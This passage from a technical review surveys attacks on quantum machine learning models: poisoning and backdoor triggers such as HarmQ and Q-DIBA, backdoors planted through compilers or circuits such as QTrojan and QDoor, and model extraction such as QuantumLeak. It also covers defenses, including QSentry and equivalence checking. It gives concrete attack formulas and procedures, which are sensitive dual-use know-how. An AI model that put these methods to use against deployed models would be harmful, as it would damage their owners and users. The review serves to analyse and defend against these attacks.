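At that rate, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time under amplitude encoding. Under angle encoding, it succeeded 28% to 35% of the time on the malware data and 34% to 90% on MNIST. At the lowest rate, altering 70 of 7,000 images was enough for the attack to succeed 96% to 98% of the time on MNIST with amplitude encoding. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 90% and 118% of the baseline in all noiseless tests. Nowmi and colleagues say amplitude encoding is vulnerable because these circuits encode the input only once, whereas the angle-encoded circuits encode it again in every layer.

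Some of this success may not come from poisoning. The pattern is an adversarial change, so it might also fool an unpoisoned model, and the published results don't show how often it does. On the malware data, success with two-layer amplitude-encoded models rose from 57% to almost 100% as the poisoning rate increased, so the training data clearly mattered there. On MNIST, however, success was already close to the maximum at the lowest poisoning rate.

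Nowmi and colleagues also conclude that this backdoor survives noise better than QUID does, because training has stored it in the model's parameters. Under noise, it still succeeded more than 95% of the time in amplitude-encoded models with two or ten layers at poisoning rates of 30% and above. However, the accuracy figures for the two-layer models are strange. Under noise, the backdoored models classified 34% of the malware samples and 44% of the digits correctly, about as many as clean models without noise. Clean models under the same stated noise managed only 7.5% and 18%. A backdoor shouldn't make a circuit that much more resistant to noise, and Nowmi and colleagues say the cause needs further study. The results for shallow angle-encoded models don't have this problem. On the malware data, the backdoor's success rate in the two-layer model at 50% poisoning was 59% without noise and 56%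 with it.

### Triggers for an unknown model

Huang and Zhang's attacker benefits from knowing the design of the victim's circuit. Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this knowledge unnecessary by optimizing the trigger against several quantum models at once. Their trigger is a universal perturbation, the kind of fixed change that Gong and Deng studied in theory. The attacker adds it to a small part of the training data and again to later inputs.

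Nowmi and colleagues describe the attack's success rates as high, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured much lower ones in *HarmQ*. They reran the attack on eight-qubit models with four classes, and it succeeded 3% of the time on MNIST and 24% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In a second paper, the same group measured 24% and 27%. Their results for Huang and Zhang's attack, between 44% and 55%, are also far below those of Nowmi and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that attack relies on classical substitutes, which may explain part of the difference. The success rates evidently depend heavily on how the attacks are reconstructed.

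Zhang and colleagues argue that triggers fail on quantum models for two reasons. Shrinking an image to fit on a few qubits blurs a small trigger into its surroundings, and shallow circuits struggle to learn sharp patterns. Their own attack therefore spreads a smooth wave over the whole image. On a grid of H rows and W columns, it changes the brightness of the cell in row i and column j by

δ(i, j) = A sin(2πfp / (HW)), with p = iW + j

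Here A is the strength of the trigger and f is the number of waves. The attacker adds this pattern to some training images and relabels them as the target class, without knowing anything about the victim's model.

The HarmQ attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time in the main experiments, which covered three circuit designs with 10 to 50 layers. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean images was at most three percentage points below that of an unpoisoned model. BadNets, a classical attack that stamps a small patch on the image, succeeded 3% of the time on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data but don't state the rate. All the tests were simulations, and no reported test included device noise.

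Zhang and colleagues' explanation for this success is weaker than the result. They rely on the fact that a circuit with angle encoding computes a sum of waves with limited frequencies. But those frequencies describe how the output oscillates as a feature's value changes, while the frequency f describes how brightness varies across the image. Their models also use amplitude encoding, to which this formula does not apply. Changing f made little difference, and the success rate stayed above 99% for every value they tried, from 0.5 to 5.

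The trigger's strength may matter more than its wave shape. Zhang and colleagues set the amplitude, A, to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single wave brightens the upper half of the picture by up to half the full range and darkens the lower half by as much. Even a crude 2 × 2 version of the trigger, which no longer resembles a wave, succeeded 82% of the time on MNIST. Testing another pattern of the same size and strength would show whether the wave shape helps. A person looking at the training images would probably notice a trigger this strong, although accuracy tests would not reveal it.

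A small patch can also work as a trigger on some quantum models. In *QSentry*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report high success rates for patch triggers on an eight-qubit model. But their model had only two classes, and they cropped the images instead of shrinking them.

### A different trigger for each input

Defenders can look for a trigger that never changes. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes Q-DIBA, an attack that avoids a fixed trigger by using a small classical network to produce a separate one for every image. Q-DIBA changes each pixel by at most 2% of the image's brightness range.

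This attack requires much more access than HarmQ because the attacker must control the training process, training the trigger network and the quantum model together. In each round, about 80% of the images are clean. Another 10% carry their own trigger and the attacker's label. The last 10% carry a trigger made for a different image but keep their correct label, which teaches the model to ignore mismatched triggers.

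Training on the model's outputs alone worked poorly on MNIST, with a 66% success rate and 85% clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to measurement, which reduces the quantum state to a few numbers and discards information that could guide training. They added a loss that compares states before measurement. It averages the density matrices of the images with matching triggers, does the same for those with mismatched triggers, and penalizes the model if the two averages are less than 1 apart. Adding this loss raised the success rate to 99% and clean accuracy to 96%.

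In simulation, the attacker can read these states directly. On a quantum processor, the attacker would have to reconstruct them from repeated measurements, and a general eight-qubit density matrix contains 65,535 independent numbers. A dishonest training provider could avoid this reconstruction by simulating the model and returning the trained angles.

The table compares the four backdoors. None of these results comes from a quantum processor.

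| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training data altered | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhang, rerun by Nowmi and colleagues | Some target-class samples and the circuit design | 1.3–3% (30% of one class) | 97–100% amplitude, 28–90% angle | 92–118% of the baseline |
| Zhao and colleagues, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | Some training samples | Not stated for the reruns | 3–27% | 89–93% |
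| HarmQ | Some training samples and their labels | Not stated | 99–100% | At most 3 points below a clean model |
| Q-DIBA | Control of training | 20%, half of it relabeled | 87–98% | 1–4 points below a clean model |

Retraining a suspect model on clean data is a common defense, but it removed neither of the two newest backdoors, HarmQ and Q-DIBA. HarmQ's attack success rate on MNIST fell from 99.95% to 85% after 15 rounds of retraining, and Q-DIBA's fell from 97% to 91% after 20 rounds.

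### Looking for unusual measurements

Wang and colleagues designed QSentry to find triggered inputs. The defender runs a set of inputs through the trained model and records the expectation value of each qubit. QSentry then compresses these values, clusters the inputs, and flags the smallest cluster as suspicious. This works if triggered inputs produce measurements unlike those of either ordinary class. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the set must include some triggered inputs.

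In simulations with handwritten 1s and 7s, Wang and colleagues tested three triggers planted through data and one planted in the circuit. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 100% only if the detector finds every triggered input and raises no false alarms. The average scores were 75.8%, 85.7% and 93.2% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Those rates apply to one of the two classes, so 1% means five triggered images among 1,000.

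All 12 individual scores are exactly what a detector would get if it found every triggered image and its only errors were false alarms. For example, with the patch trigger at 1%, QSentry flagged seven images when five had triggers, which gives a score of 83.3% if all five were among the seven. The 12 tests would then have between two and 13 false alarms per 1,000 images, which is manageable for someone who can inspect the flagged images. The reported tests don't show how often QSentry would report a backdoor in a model that has none, which could happen because a clustering algorithm always produces a smallest cluster.

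Wang and colleagues also ran Q-Detection on this task, and QSentry's F1 score was about one to two points higher in each test. At the 1% rate, only five images had triggers, so a two-point difference amounts to less than one false alarm, and the two methods performed about equally well.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that QSentry needs many measurements, that they tested it mainly on small two-class models, and that an attacker could design a trigger that produces ordinary measurements. It is unclear whether QSentry would catch the newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that images with the HarmQ trigger form a separate cluster of quantum states before measurement, which might make them easy for QSentry to find. Neither of their two attacks stood out when they tested them against a different detector, which looks for outliers among the model's internal features.

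### How much data an attacker would have to control

Measuring poisoning as a share of the training set predates these attacks. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (2017) defined a quantum poisoning attack as replacing a fraction of the training vectors, and considered this plausible if the attacker supplies part of the data or has partial access to the machine that stores the data. Debus and colleagues name similar attackers: a data supplier, a user who can contribute samples, or an untrusted provider who can write to the data pipeline.

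Changing 50% of the labels is unrealistic for most of these attackers. On the full MNIST training set, that means 30,000 labels, which only the main supplier or someone inside the pipeline could change. The attack would also be easy to detect, because testing the model on a few hundred trusted images would show that it performed no better than chance.

A rate of 10% is more plausible, partly because quantum models often train on very little data. Mitarai and colleagues used 200 labeled points, so an attacker would need only 20 wrong labels to reach that rate. The model's owner could also mistake the damage for ordinary poor training. When QUID poisoned 10% of the labels, the ten-layer angle-encoded model's accuracy on MNIST fell from 56% to 45%, and an owner who had never trained such a model might not find 45% surprising.

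Backdoors require less data than wrong labels and leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, so they are the greater threat from contributors with limited access. In the test by Nowmi and colleagues, the 70 altered images made up 1% of the training set and all had correct labels. Debus and colleagues suggest checking for outliers and training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single sample can influence the finished model. That limit weakens quickly when an attacker controls many samples. If one sample can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.1, 70 samples together can change it by a factor of up to about 790.

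## Backdoors inserted in the circuit or the compiler

A quantum model uses gates to load its input, so each new input produces a new circuit that someone has to compile. Whoever supplies the circuit, the compiler or its settings can interfere with predictions without altering the training data. For this reason, Debus and colleagues consider inserted gates the obvious way to plant a backdoor in a quantum model.

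### Canceling the input

Chu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *QTrojan*, add three rotations to each qubit, one before the encoding gate and two after it. Their effect is easiest to see on the Bloch sphere, a picture in which every state of a qubit is a point on a globe and |0⟩ is the north pole. The encoding gate R_Y(x) turns the globe about a horizontal axis, the Y axis. QTrojan first applies R_X(π/2), which moves the qubit from the pole to a point on that axis. A rotation doesn't move points on its own axis, so the encoding has no effect. R_X(3π/2) then returns the qubit to the pole, and R_Y(θ) turns it to a state of the attacker's choice. With the first gate on the right,

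R_Y(θ) R_X(3π/2) R_Y(x) R_X(π/2)|0⟩ = R_Y(θ)|0⟩

up to a phase that no measurement can detect. In the one-qubit model, the output becomes cos θ instead of cos x, and every input gets the same label. When the three added angles are zero, the gates do nothing.

The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a few lines to a configuration file, which compilers read to get a processor's latest calibration. The lines set the three angles but look like routine corrections. Chu and colleagues assume that the compiler and the processor are honest, so the attacker has to supply the circuit and also tamper with the file. Training the circuit on clean data doesn't remove the backdoor, because it doesn't adjust the added gates. The victim can't detect these gates from the running time, because the compiled control pulses last as long as those of the original encoding.

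Chu and colleagues simulated a 16-qubit model with the noise of an IBM processor and reduced each MNIST image to 16 values. With the backdoor off, the model's accuracy was 98.25% when classifying two digits and 58.6% when classifying four, the same as without the added gates. Turning the backdoor on made the model assign every image to the target class in both tasks. In the two-digit task, a single R_X(π/2) gate on one qubit was enough, perhaps because the model relied mainly on that qubit's feature. In the four-digit task, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one gate and every time with four gates.

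Forcing the model to give the same answer for every input is easier than choosing that answer. The class a given state belongs to depends on angles that the victim trains later, and the paper doesn't explain how an attacker who lacks those angles would find the right θ. The attacker could solve this by using a different θ for each qubit to reproduce the encoding of a genuine image from the target class.

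### Why the attack failed on more classes

Nowmi and colleagues tried QTrojan on their nine-qubit, angle-encoded models, with class 0 as the target and θ set to π/4. The best success rates without noise were 17.1% on the ten MNIST digits and 7.4% on the 23 malware classes, where random guessing would give about 10% and 4.3%. The other four results were below random guessing. Simulated depolarizing noise raised the best MNIST result only to 20.8%. With the backdoor off, accuracy without noise was 98% to 113% of the baseline.

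Nowmi and colleagues attribute the 17.1% success rate to the number of classes. They argue that the fixed state has to compete with many more directions that the final neural network layer has learned to associate with other classes. This could explain why the model chose the wrong class, but not why its answer varied. A fixed state gives the same answer for every input, so without noise the success rate of any one model must be 0% or 100%. The average over their three training runs could then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A rate of 17.1% means that the input was still affecting the predictions.

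The most likely reason is that their circuits encode the input again in every layer. QTrojan's first rotation moves the qubit's state to the Y axis only if the qubit starts at |0⟩. By the second layer, trained gates have moved and entangled the qubits, so the same rotation no longer cancels the encoding.

The replication therefore shows that these particular gates don't work on every design, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker who controls the compiler could do. That attacker could replace the victim's input angles in every layer with those of an image from the target class. The model would then give the target label whenever it classifies that image correctly, however many classes there are.

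### A backdoor that compilation switches on

Two-qubit gates cause many of a quantum processor's errors. Approximate synthesis, a type of compilation, uses fewer of them by accepting a circuit that does almost the same thing as the original. Chu, Chen and colleagues exploit this step in *QDoor* (2023). One of their clothing classifiers needed 32 CNOT gates with exact compilation and 16 with approximate compilation. If each gate fails 1.8% of the time, as they assume, approximate compilation raises the chance of a run without a CNOT error from 56% to 75%.

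The user sets a limit on how far the compiled operation V may differ from the original U. A common measure of the difference is

1 − |Tr(U†V)| / 2ⁿ

This is an average over the whole space of states, so it can be small even when V changes a few of them greatly. With eight qubits and a limit of 0.01, V could swap the results for two of the 256 strings of zeros and ones, as long as it left the other 254 unchanged.

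QDoor trains a model to behave differently before and after compilation. It minimizes

L(f(x), y) + λ Σ [αL(f(x_t), y) + βL(f̂(x_t), y_t)]

Here f is the original circuit, f̂ is a compiled version, x_t is an input with a trigger, y is the correct label and y_t is the attacker's label. The constants λ, α and β weight the terms, and the sum covers the versions the compiler is likely to produce. The first two losses train the original circuit to output y even when the trigger is present, while the third trains the compiled circuit to output y_t when it is.

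The attacker uploads the trained model to a public repository and waits for someone to compile it. The attacker does not need to tamper with the compiler, but has to know its search method, the processor's gates and the approximate limit that the user will set.

The main tests used eight-qubit models. Images were reduced to eight values, and the trigger occupied one of them. The iris classifier had two qubits. Chu, Chen and colleagues report results from two IBM processors, Melbourne and the noisier Cambridge. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs and then attack success rate, with a compilation limit of 0.01.

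| Task | Before compilation | Melbourne | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 2 classes | 100% / 0% | 94.3% / 100% | 91.5% / 95.6% |
| MNIST, 2 classes | 96.4% / 0% | 96.1% / 100% | 94.7% / 92.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 classes | 82.5% / 0% | 84.2% / 99.8% | 82.1% / 93.0% |
| MNIST, 4 classes | 64.4% / 0% | 57.4% / 68.6% | 51.3% / 62.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 classes | 63.8% / 0% | 58.2% / 78.6% | 47.9% / 81.1% |

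Before compilation, a standard detector for classical networks found a conventional backdoor in the same kind of circuit in less than five minutes. Such a detector has nothing to find in a QDoor circuit at that stage. The user's limit does not have to match the attacker's exactly. On Melbourne, limits from 0.001 to 0.1 activated a backdoor trained for 0.01 with little loss of success.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. On Cambridge, at the same limit, *QDoor* reports the accuracy of the unattacked two-digit model as 56.3% in one comparison and 83.6% in another. The backdoored model reached 94.7%, although the attack includes nothing that would protect a circuit from noise. A success rate of exactly 0% before compilation is also surprising for the four-class models, because they misclassify more than a third of clean images.

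### Sabotage with SWAP gates

An attacker may want to ruin a model rather than control it. *SQUASH* (Kumar, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attacks a hybrid network in which classical layers reduce an image to two numbers and a two-qubit circuit processes them. The circuit compares two states using a swap test. An extra qubit controls whether the states are swapped, and the probability of measuring that qubit as 0 is (1 + F)/2, where F is the fidelity between the states. A final classical layer uses the results to choose a class.

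In one attack scenario, the victim downloads the model from GitHub along with a malicious configuration file, which inserts extra SWAP operations into the circuit. The untargeted attack disturbs all the qubits, while the targeted one is meant to make the model misclassify a single class. All the results come from simulations.

| Task | Clean accuracy | After three untargeted insertions | Target class after targeted attack | All classes after targeted attack |
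|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 classes | 95.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR, 2 classes | 91.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | 93.9% | 19.3% | 20.9% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 78.9% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 73.9% |

The untargeted attack lowers the two-class model's accuracy to 21.8%, which means the model is systematically reversing its answers. A user could restore most of the accuracy by swapping the two labels. Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to disrupted entanglement and unreliable fidelities, but random disturbance would leave the model right about half the time.

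The targeted results are less convincing. On both CIFAR tasks, the accuracy and loss reported for the target class are identical to those for all classes in the untargeted attack. On ten-class MNIST, the overall accuracy matches, to the last decimal, the value obtained by assuming that the other nine digits keep their clean accuracy of 92.3%, so it may have been calculated rather than measured.

### Trojans in compilers and control software

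A Trojan is a malicious addition hidden in something useful. In *Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks*, Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal (2025) insert either gates that act as noise or Hadamard gates, which turn |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Their most damaging Trojan lowered the accuracy of a two-class quantum model by 23%. In the one-qubit model, for example, a Hadamard gate just before the measurement changes the output from cos x to sin x, which is positive for every input between 0 and π, so the model always predicts class A.

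Nowmi and colleagues describe other attacks that could be carried out from inside the compiler or the provider, but did not test them. The attacker could falsify the map of which qubits are connected, change the control pulses, or add gates controlled by a spare qubit. Such gates do nothing while the spare qubit is 0, and the attacker activates them by flipping it to 1. Nowmi and colleagues say that some of these Trojans could stay inactive in simulation and act only on hardware.

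Attackers may also be able to exploit error-mitigation software, which reduces the effect of noise on the final results without correcting errors during the computation. In *QNBAD*, Chu, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe backdoors induced by quantum noise in zero-noise extrapolation, a method that runs a circuit at several noise levels and estimates the noise-free answer from the trend. They note that users often start from parameters optimized for an earlier problem, partly to avoid barren plateaus. An attacker could supply such parameters.

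### Checking what the compiler produced

The most direct defense is equivalence checking, which tests whether the compiled circuit performs the same operation as the one the user submitted. If U and V are the unitary matrices of the two circuits on n qubits, and |Tr(U†V)| equals 2ⁿ, the circuits differ at most by an undetectable global phase. Compilers legitimately move qubits, so the checker has to account for their final positions, and counting SWAP gates isn't enough.

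For nine qubits, U is a table of 512 × 512 numbers, which an ordinary computer handles easily, but for 30 qubits it has about 10¹⁸ entries. Checking tools can avoid writing out the whole table when the two circuits have a similar structure, but comparing arbitrary circuits becomes infeasible as they grow.

Even a perfect check can only compare the circuits it receives:

| Attack | When the check reveals it |
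|---|---|
| QTrojan | If the user's reference circuit has the added angles set to zero |
| QDoor | Only if the check is so strict that it also rejects honest approximate compilation |
| SQUASH or inserted Hadamard gates | If the user kept a copy from before the tampering |
| Gates controlled by a spare qubit | If the check includes that qubit in both of its states |
| Changes made after the provider receives the circuit | Never |

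As Debus and colleagues point out, equivalence checking works only if users compile the circuit themselves. If the provider compiles it without showing them the result, they have no compiled circuit to compare with the original. Local compilation solves that problem, and under angle encoding it can also hide the data from the compiler. The user compiles the circuit once with placeholders for the input angles, checks it, and fills in the values afterwards. But the provider still turns the gates into control pulses, and a dishonest provider could run a different circuit.

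Debus and colleagues also suggest auditing compilers and restricting approximate synthesis to known libraries. These measures help against a tampered compiler but would not stop QDoor, because its malicious part is in the trained angles. Chu, Chen and colleagues tested QDoor with BQSKit, an ordinary quantum compiler. Exact compilation should keep QDoor inactive, but it uses more two-qubit gates, which cause more errors. A user who needs approximate compilation can instead run a backdoor detector on the compiled circuit, as *QDoor* suggests, or retrain the model on trusted data.

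### How this differs from an ordinary supply-chain attack

Most of these attacks begin with a download from an untrusted source, as ordinary software supply-chain attacks do. In SQUASH, the configuration file runs the attacker's code on the victim's computer. An attacker with that much access could change the model's answers directly, without altering a quantum circuit. Ordinary precautions also work against these attacks. For example, a digital signature on calibration files would block QTrojan's switch unless the attacker controlled the signing key or the publisher.

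Tampering is harder to notice in quantum computing than in ordinary software. Programmers can pause ordinary software and inspect its memory, but Wang and colleagues note that measuring a quantum circuit partway through destroys the superposition. Calibration files and compiled circuits also change routinely, so a change is not suspicious in itself. Noise can also cause poor results, so if the accuracy of a classifier for the ten digits fell from 92% to 85%, as Kumar and colleagues report for their targeted attack, its owner might blame the processor.

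Testing each digit separately on a few dozen labeled images would expose that attack, because accuracy on the targeted digit was only 21%. A similar test would detect QTrojan only while the backdoor was switched on, so the user would have to mix labeled images into every batch. Neither test would catch QDoor, which barely affects clean images, or a malicious compiler that recognizes the test images and leaves them alone.

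## Copying a model through queries or compiled circuits

Training a quantum model takes many shots and often scarce data, so a trained model is worth stealing. *Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2022) lists what a thief could take from its circuit: the data in the encoding gates, the type of encoding, the design of the trainable part, and the numbers of parameters, qubits and layers. A customer can copy the model's behavior by sending queries and training an imitation on the answers. An insider at the provider can read the compiled circuit and work back to the original design and angles. Either copy saves the thief the fee for each prediction and can serve as the substitute model in a transferred evasion attack.

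### Quantum models as sums of waves

The number of queries a copy needs depends on how many unknown numbers determine the model's output. Under angle encoding, the output is the sum of waves introduced earlier, and Schuld, Sweke and Meyer showed in 2021 how the encoding fixes its frequencies. An encoding gate e^(−ixG) multiplies parts of the quantum state by phases e^(−iλx), where the numbers λ are the eigenvalues of G. An expectation value multiplies amplitudes by the complex conjugates of other amplitudes, so x appears only in terms of the form e^(i(λⱼ − λₖ)x). For R_Y the eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and their differences are −1, 0 and 1. A model that encodes one feature once therefore computes

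f(x) = a + b cos x + c sin x

however many trainable gates surround the encoding gate. Three exact values fix the whole function:

a = [f(0) + f(π)]/2, b = [f(0) − f(π)]/2, c = f(π/2) − a

Suppose the owner of the one-qubit model has trained θ to 0.3. Queries at 0, π/2 and π return 0.955, −0.296 and −0.955, so a = 0, b = 0.955 and c = −0.296. These coefficients give cos(x + 0.3), so the attacker has recovered the trained angle as well as the model's behavior. In larger circuits, different sets of angles can produce the same coefficients, so an attacker can copy the behavior perfectly without learning the angles.

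Encoding a feature r times adds frequencies up to r, which gives 2r + 1 coefficients. With N features, there can be up to (2r + 1)^N coefficients. Nine features allow up to 3⁹ = 19,683 coefficients if each is encoded once, and up to 5⁹ = 1,953,125 if each is encoded twice.

With amplitude encoding, the output is f(x) = xᵀAx/‖x‖², as in the discussion of evasion attacks, and the unknowns are the N(N + 1)/2 independent entries of the symmetric matrix A, where N is the number of features. Under both encodings the output is linear in the unknowns, so an attacker who knows the encoding can find them by solving linear equations, without training a circuit. This also works when the device has constant noise, because noise acts linearly on the quantum state too, and the attacker then copies the noisy model.

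### How many shots a copy takes

A real service returns averages with shot noise. If a model has K unknown numbers and the attacker spreads T shots evenly over well-chosen inputs, the copy's typical error is at most about √(K/T). With 1,000 shots per unknown, this bound is about 0.03, the same as the shot noise in one 1,000-shot answer from the original. The table applies this rate, assuming 100 microseconds per shot.

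| Model | Unknown numbers per output | Shots for a typical error of 0.03 | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature, angle-encoded once | 3 | 3,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 9 features, angle-encoded once | 19,683 | 20 million | 33 minutes |
| 9 features, angle-encoded twice | 1,953,125 | 2 billion | 54 hours |
| 20 features, angle-encoded once | 3.5 billion | 3.5 trillion | 11 years |
| 8 features, amplitude-encoded | 36 | 36,000 | 4 seconds |
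| 512 features, amplitude-encoded | 131,328 | 131 million | 3.6 hours |

These counts are upper limits, and the structure of a real circuit can greatly reduce them. In a shallow circuit, a measured qubit may depend on only a few of the others. If four of the nine features that are encoded once influence it, 81 coefficients are enough. Because the output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, the squared magnitudes of the coefficients of the waves e^(iωx) add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 coefficients can be above 0.1 in magnitude. If a few waves dominate, methods that search for sparse solutions need far fewer queries than there are coefficients, although many small waves can together still have an important effect on the output.

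The trainable gates limit the model further. A nine-qubit circuit with two layers has perhaps 72 adjustable angles, which cannot set 1.95 million coefficients independently. An attacker who guesses the circuit's design can fit those 72 angles instead of the coefficients, though training may get stuck in a poor solution.

Copying also weakens the protection that shot noise seemed to offer against evasion attacks. In the 784-pixel model that Li and colleagues simulated, each pixel sets the phase of one amplitude, so each output depends on about 615,000 unknown numbers. Their attacker needed more than 500 million shots to measure an accurate gradient for one image. By the estimate above, one to two billion shots would produce a copy whose gradients are about as accurate, and the attacker could then alter any number of images without using the quantum processor again.

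### A surrogate is also a stolen copy

Owners may want to make such copies themselves. In *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models* (2023), Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer define a classical surrogate as a classical model that reproduces a trained quantum model's outputs and can be obtained from it efficiently. They show that large classes of models with repeated angle encoding have one. The owner trains the model on a quantum processor, queries it, fits a sum of waves to its outputs, and then makes predictions on an ordinary computer.

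A customer who knows the encoding and can choose inputs freely can follow the same procedure without the owner's permission, then run the copy without a quantum processor. If a surrogate is easy to build, the model is therefore easy to steal, and its owner has little reason to keep running it on quantum hardware. A model with too many frequencies to fit is safer from this method, though a model trained to imitate it may still be accurate on the inputs that matter.

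Copying the model is harder for a customer if the service compresses or rescales the data before encoding it, because the customer then can't set the rotation angles directly. *Quantum Quandaries* (2025) describes how an insider could provide part of the missing information by inferring the encoding from traces that transpilation leaves in the circuit.

### Extraction experiments

Published extraction attacks train a substitute circuit instead of solving for coefficients. Fu, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *QuantumLeak*, attacked four-qubit models that separated two classes of images on IBM's 27-qubit Auckland processor. They reduced each image to eight values and queried the victim with 6,000 images three times over a day, because the device's noise drifts. They then trained several substitutes on random subsets of the answers, a technique called bagging, and let them vote. For training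 they used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of badly wrong answers:

L(a) = a²/2 if |a| ≤ δ, and δ(|a| − δ/2) otherwise

Here a is the error on one answer and δ is a chosen threshold. Beyond the threshold, the loss grows linearly with the error instead of quadratically.

Kundu, Kundu and Ghosh (2024), in *Evaluating Efficacy of Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses on Quantum Neural Networks*, used a simulator with added noise and only 700 queries, the same as the number of examples used to train the victim model. Their attacker had no images from the victim's task. To copy a model trained on digits, for example, the attacker sent images of clothing, letters and handwritten Japanese characters from the Kuzushiji dataset.

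| Experiment and task | Answers collected | Victim's accuracy | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumLeak, digits 0 and 1 | 18,000 | 86.2% | 86.8% | not tested |
| QuantumLeak, digits 2 and 3 | 18,000 | 81.4% | 81.5% | not tested |
| QuantumLeak, T-shirts and trousers | 18,000 | 75.5% | 75.7% | not tested |
| QuantumLeak, pullovers and dresses | 18,000 | 76.1% | 75.8% | not tested |
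| Kundu and colleagues, 4 digits | 700 | 89.6% | 88.0% | 72.6% |
| Kundu and colleagues, 4 kinds of clothing | 700 | 85.6% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Kundu and colleagues, 4 Japanese characters | 700 | 79.6% | 77.6% | 68.0% |

The QuantumLeak copies were about as accurate as the victims were on the noisy device. The small differences aren't meaningful because the test sets had only 500 images. CloudLeak, an extraction attack designed for classical models, produced copies that were 69% to 79% accurate under the same conditions. However, the best substitutes used the victim's own circuit design. Fu and colleagues argue that few designs are in common use, so an attacker would probably have the right one among the candidates.

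The experiment gives little indication of how few queries would be enough. With the amplitude encoding the paper describes, eight values leave at most 36 unknown numbers per output, so the attacker collected 500 answers for each unknown. The stolen models also had little value, because anyone can download labeled digits, and Fu and Chen later trained a different circuit to 98.8% accuracy on MNIST in simulation. Copying makes more sense where labels are expensive, as in medicine.

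The simulated attack by Kundu and colleagues is more worrying in this respect because it used unrelated images, although completely random inputs worked much less well. The small number of queries is less surprising given that, according to the preprint, the victim models and copies had four qubits. If an n-qubit circuit encodes its input only at the start, each output is linear in at most 4ⁿ unknown numbers, or 256 for four qubits. The final classical layer doesn't hide these numbers from someone who receives every class probability, since the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is also linear in them. Returning only the label removes this information, and it lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

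Kundu and colleagues also found that simple circuits, including one with no entangling gates, made better copies than the most complex circuit they tried. They suspect the reason is that circuits with fewer gates accumulate less noise. An ordinary computer can simulate an unentangled circuit one qubit at a time, so an attacker could match much of these models' accuracy without a quantum processor.

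### How much device noise hinders the thief

Fu and Chen (2024), two members of the QuantumLeak team, repeated the attack under tighter conditions in *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching*. They used 3,000 images, queried five times over a day on IBM's Quebec processor. QuantumLeak's advantage over CloudLeak was less than 2.5 percentage points, down from 5.0–7.4 in the original experiments. On a single qubit, the error rate of one-qubit gates varied by 31% in one day.

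Their improved attack uses this variation to separate images whose answers stayed stable from those whose answers changed between rounds. Two substitute circuits then train side by side, each on the examples that the other fits best, and the attack discards more of the unstable images than of the stable ones. The resulting copies were 6.5 to 9.5 points more accurate than CloudLeak's and 0.1 to 3.7 points more accurate than QuantumLeak's. Those ranges imply that QuantumLeak beat CloudLeak by at least 2.8 points on every task in the main experiments, which used a different victim circuit from the first test. QuantumLeak's advantage seems to depend on the circuit as well as on the noise.

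*CopyQNN* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of answers used to copy a model from 18,000 to 200 on IBM's Brisbane processor. The attack discards answers that noise seems to have spoiled and uses transfer learning, starting the copy from what a model has learned on other data. QuantumLeak did no better than guessing on three of ten tasks. Noise can therefore defeat a particular attack, but better data cleaning has so far let attackers succeed with fewer queries.

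Owners can try to make copying harder by randomly varying how their service answers queries. Kundu and colleagues tested a service that switches at random between two devices, and another that switches between two differently designed models, each on its own device. The first defense changed the predicted label for 8% to 10% of queries, and the second for 11% to 16%. Honest customers receive these altered labels too. Copies trained on the altered answers were about as accurate as before, except for a drop of about 13% on clothing images with the second defense. Random switching probably fails because the attacker learns the average of the two models, which has the same mathematical form as either model before the final classical layer.

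Other work is more hopeful about combining models. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* describes bagging as a popular way to make models harder to extract, and *Adversarial Threats in Quantum Machine Learning* (Ghosh, Kundu and Ghosh, 2025) also lists ensembles as a defense. QuantumLeak, however, used bagging to improve the copy.

### Reading the design out of a compiled circuit

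An insider at the provider can work from the compiled circuit instead of inferring the model from its answers. In *The Quantum Imitation Game*, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) consider an untrusted provider that tries to recover the original design and angles from this circuit. A thief can already run the compiled version on the same processor or use a compiler to translate it for another. But the original is easier to retrain, adapt and move to other hardware, because transpilation may have added gates and merged angles.

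For a single gate, the recovery takes one subtraction. Many IBM processors build rotations from R_Z and a fixed gate called √X. Apart from an undetectable phase, and with the first gate on the right,

R_Y(θ) = R_Z(π) √X R_Z(θ + π) √X

An insider who recognizes this pattern reads the middle angle and subtracts π. Several rotations in a row on one qubit always reduce to three angles. A layer of R_Z, R_Y and R_Z, like the one in QuantumLeak's victim model, has three, so the insider can generally calculate them. If the original had more than three, the insider can't tell which angles the owner used, but can find an equivalent set.

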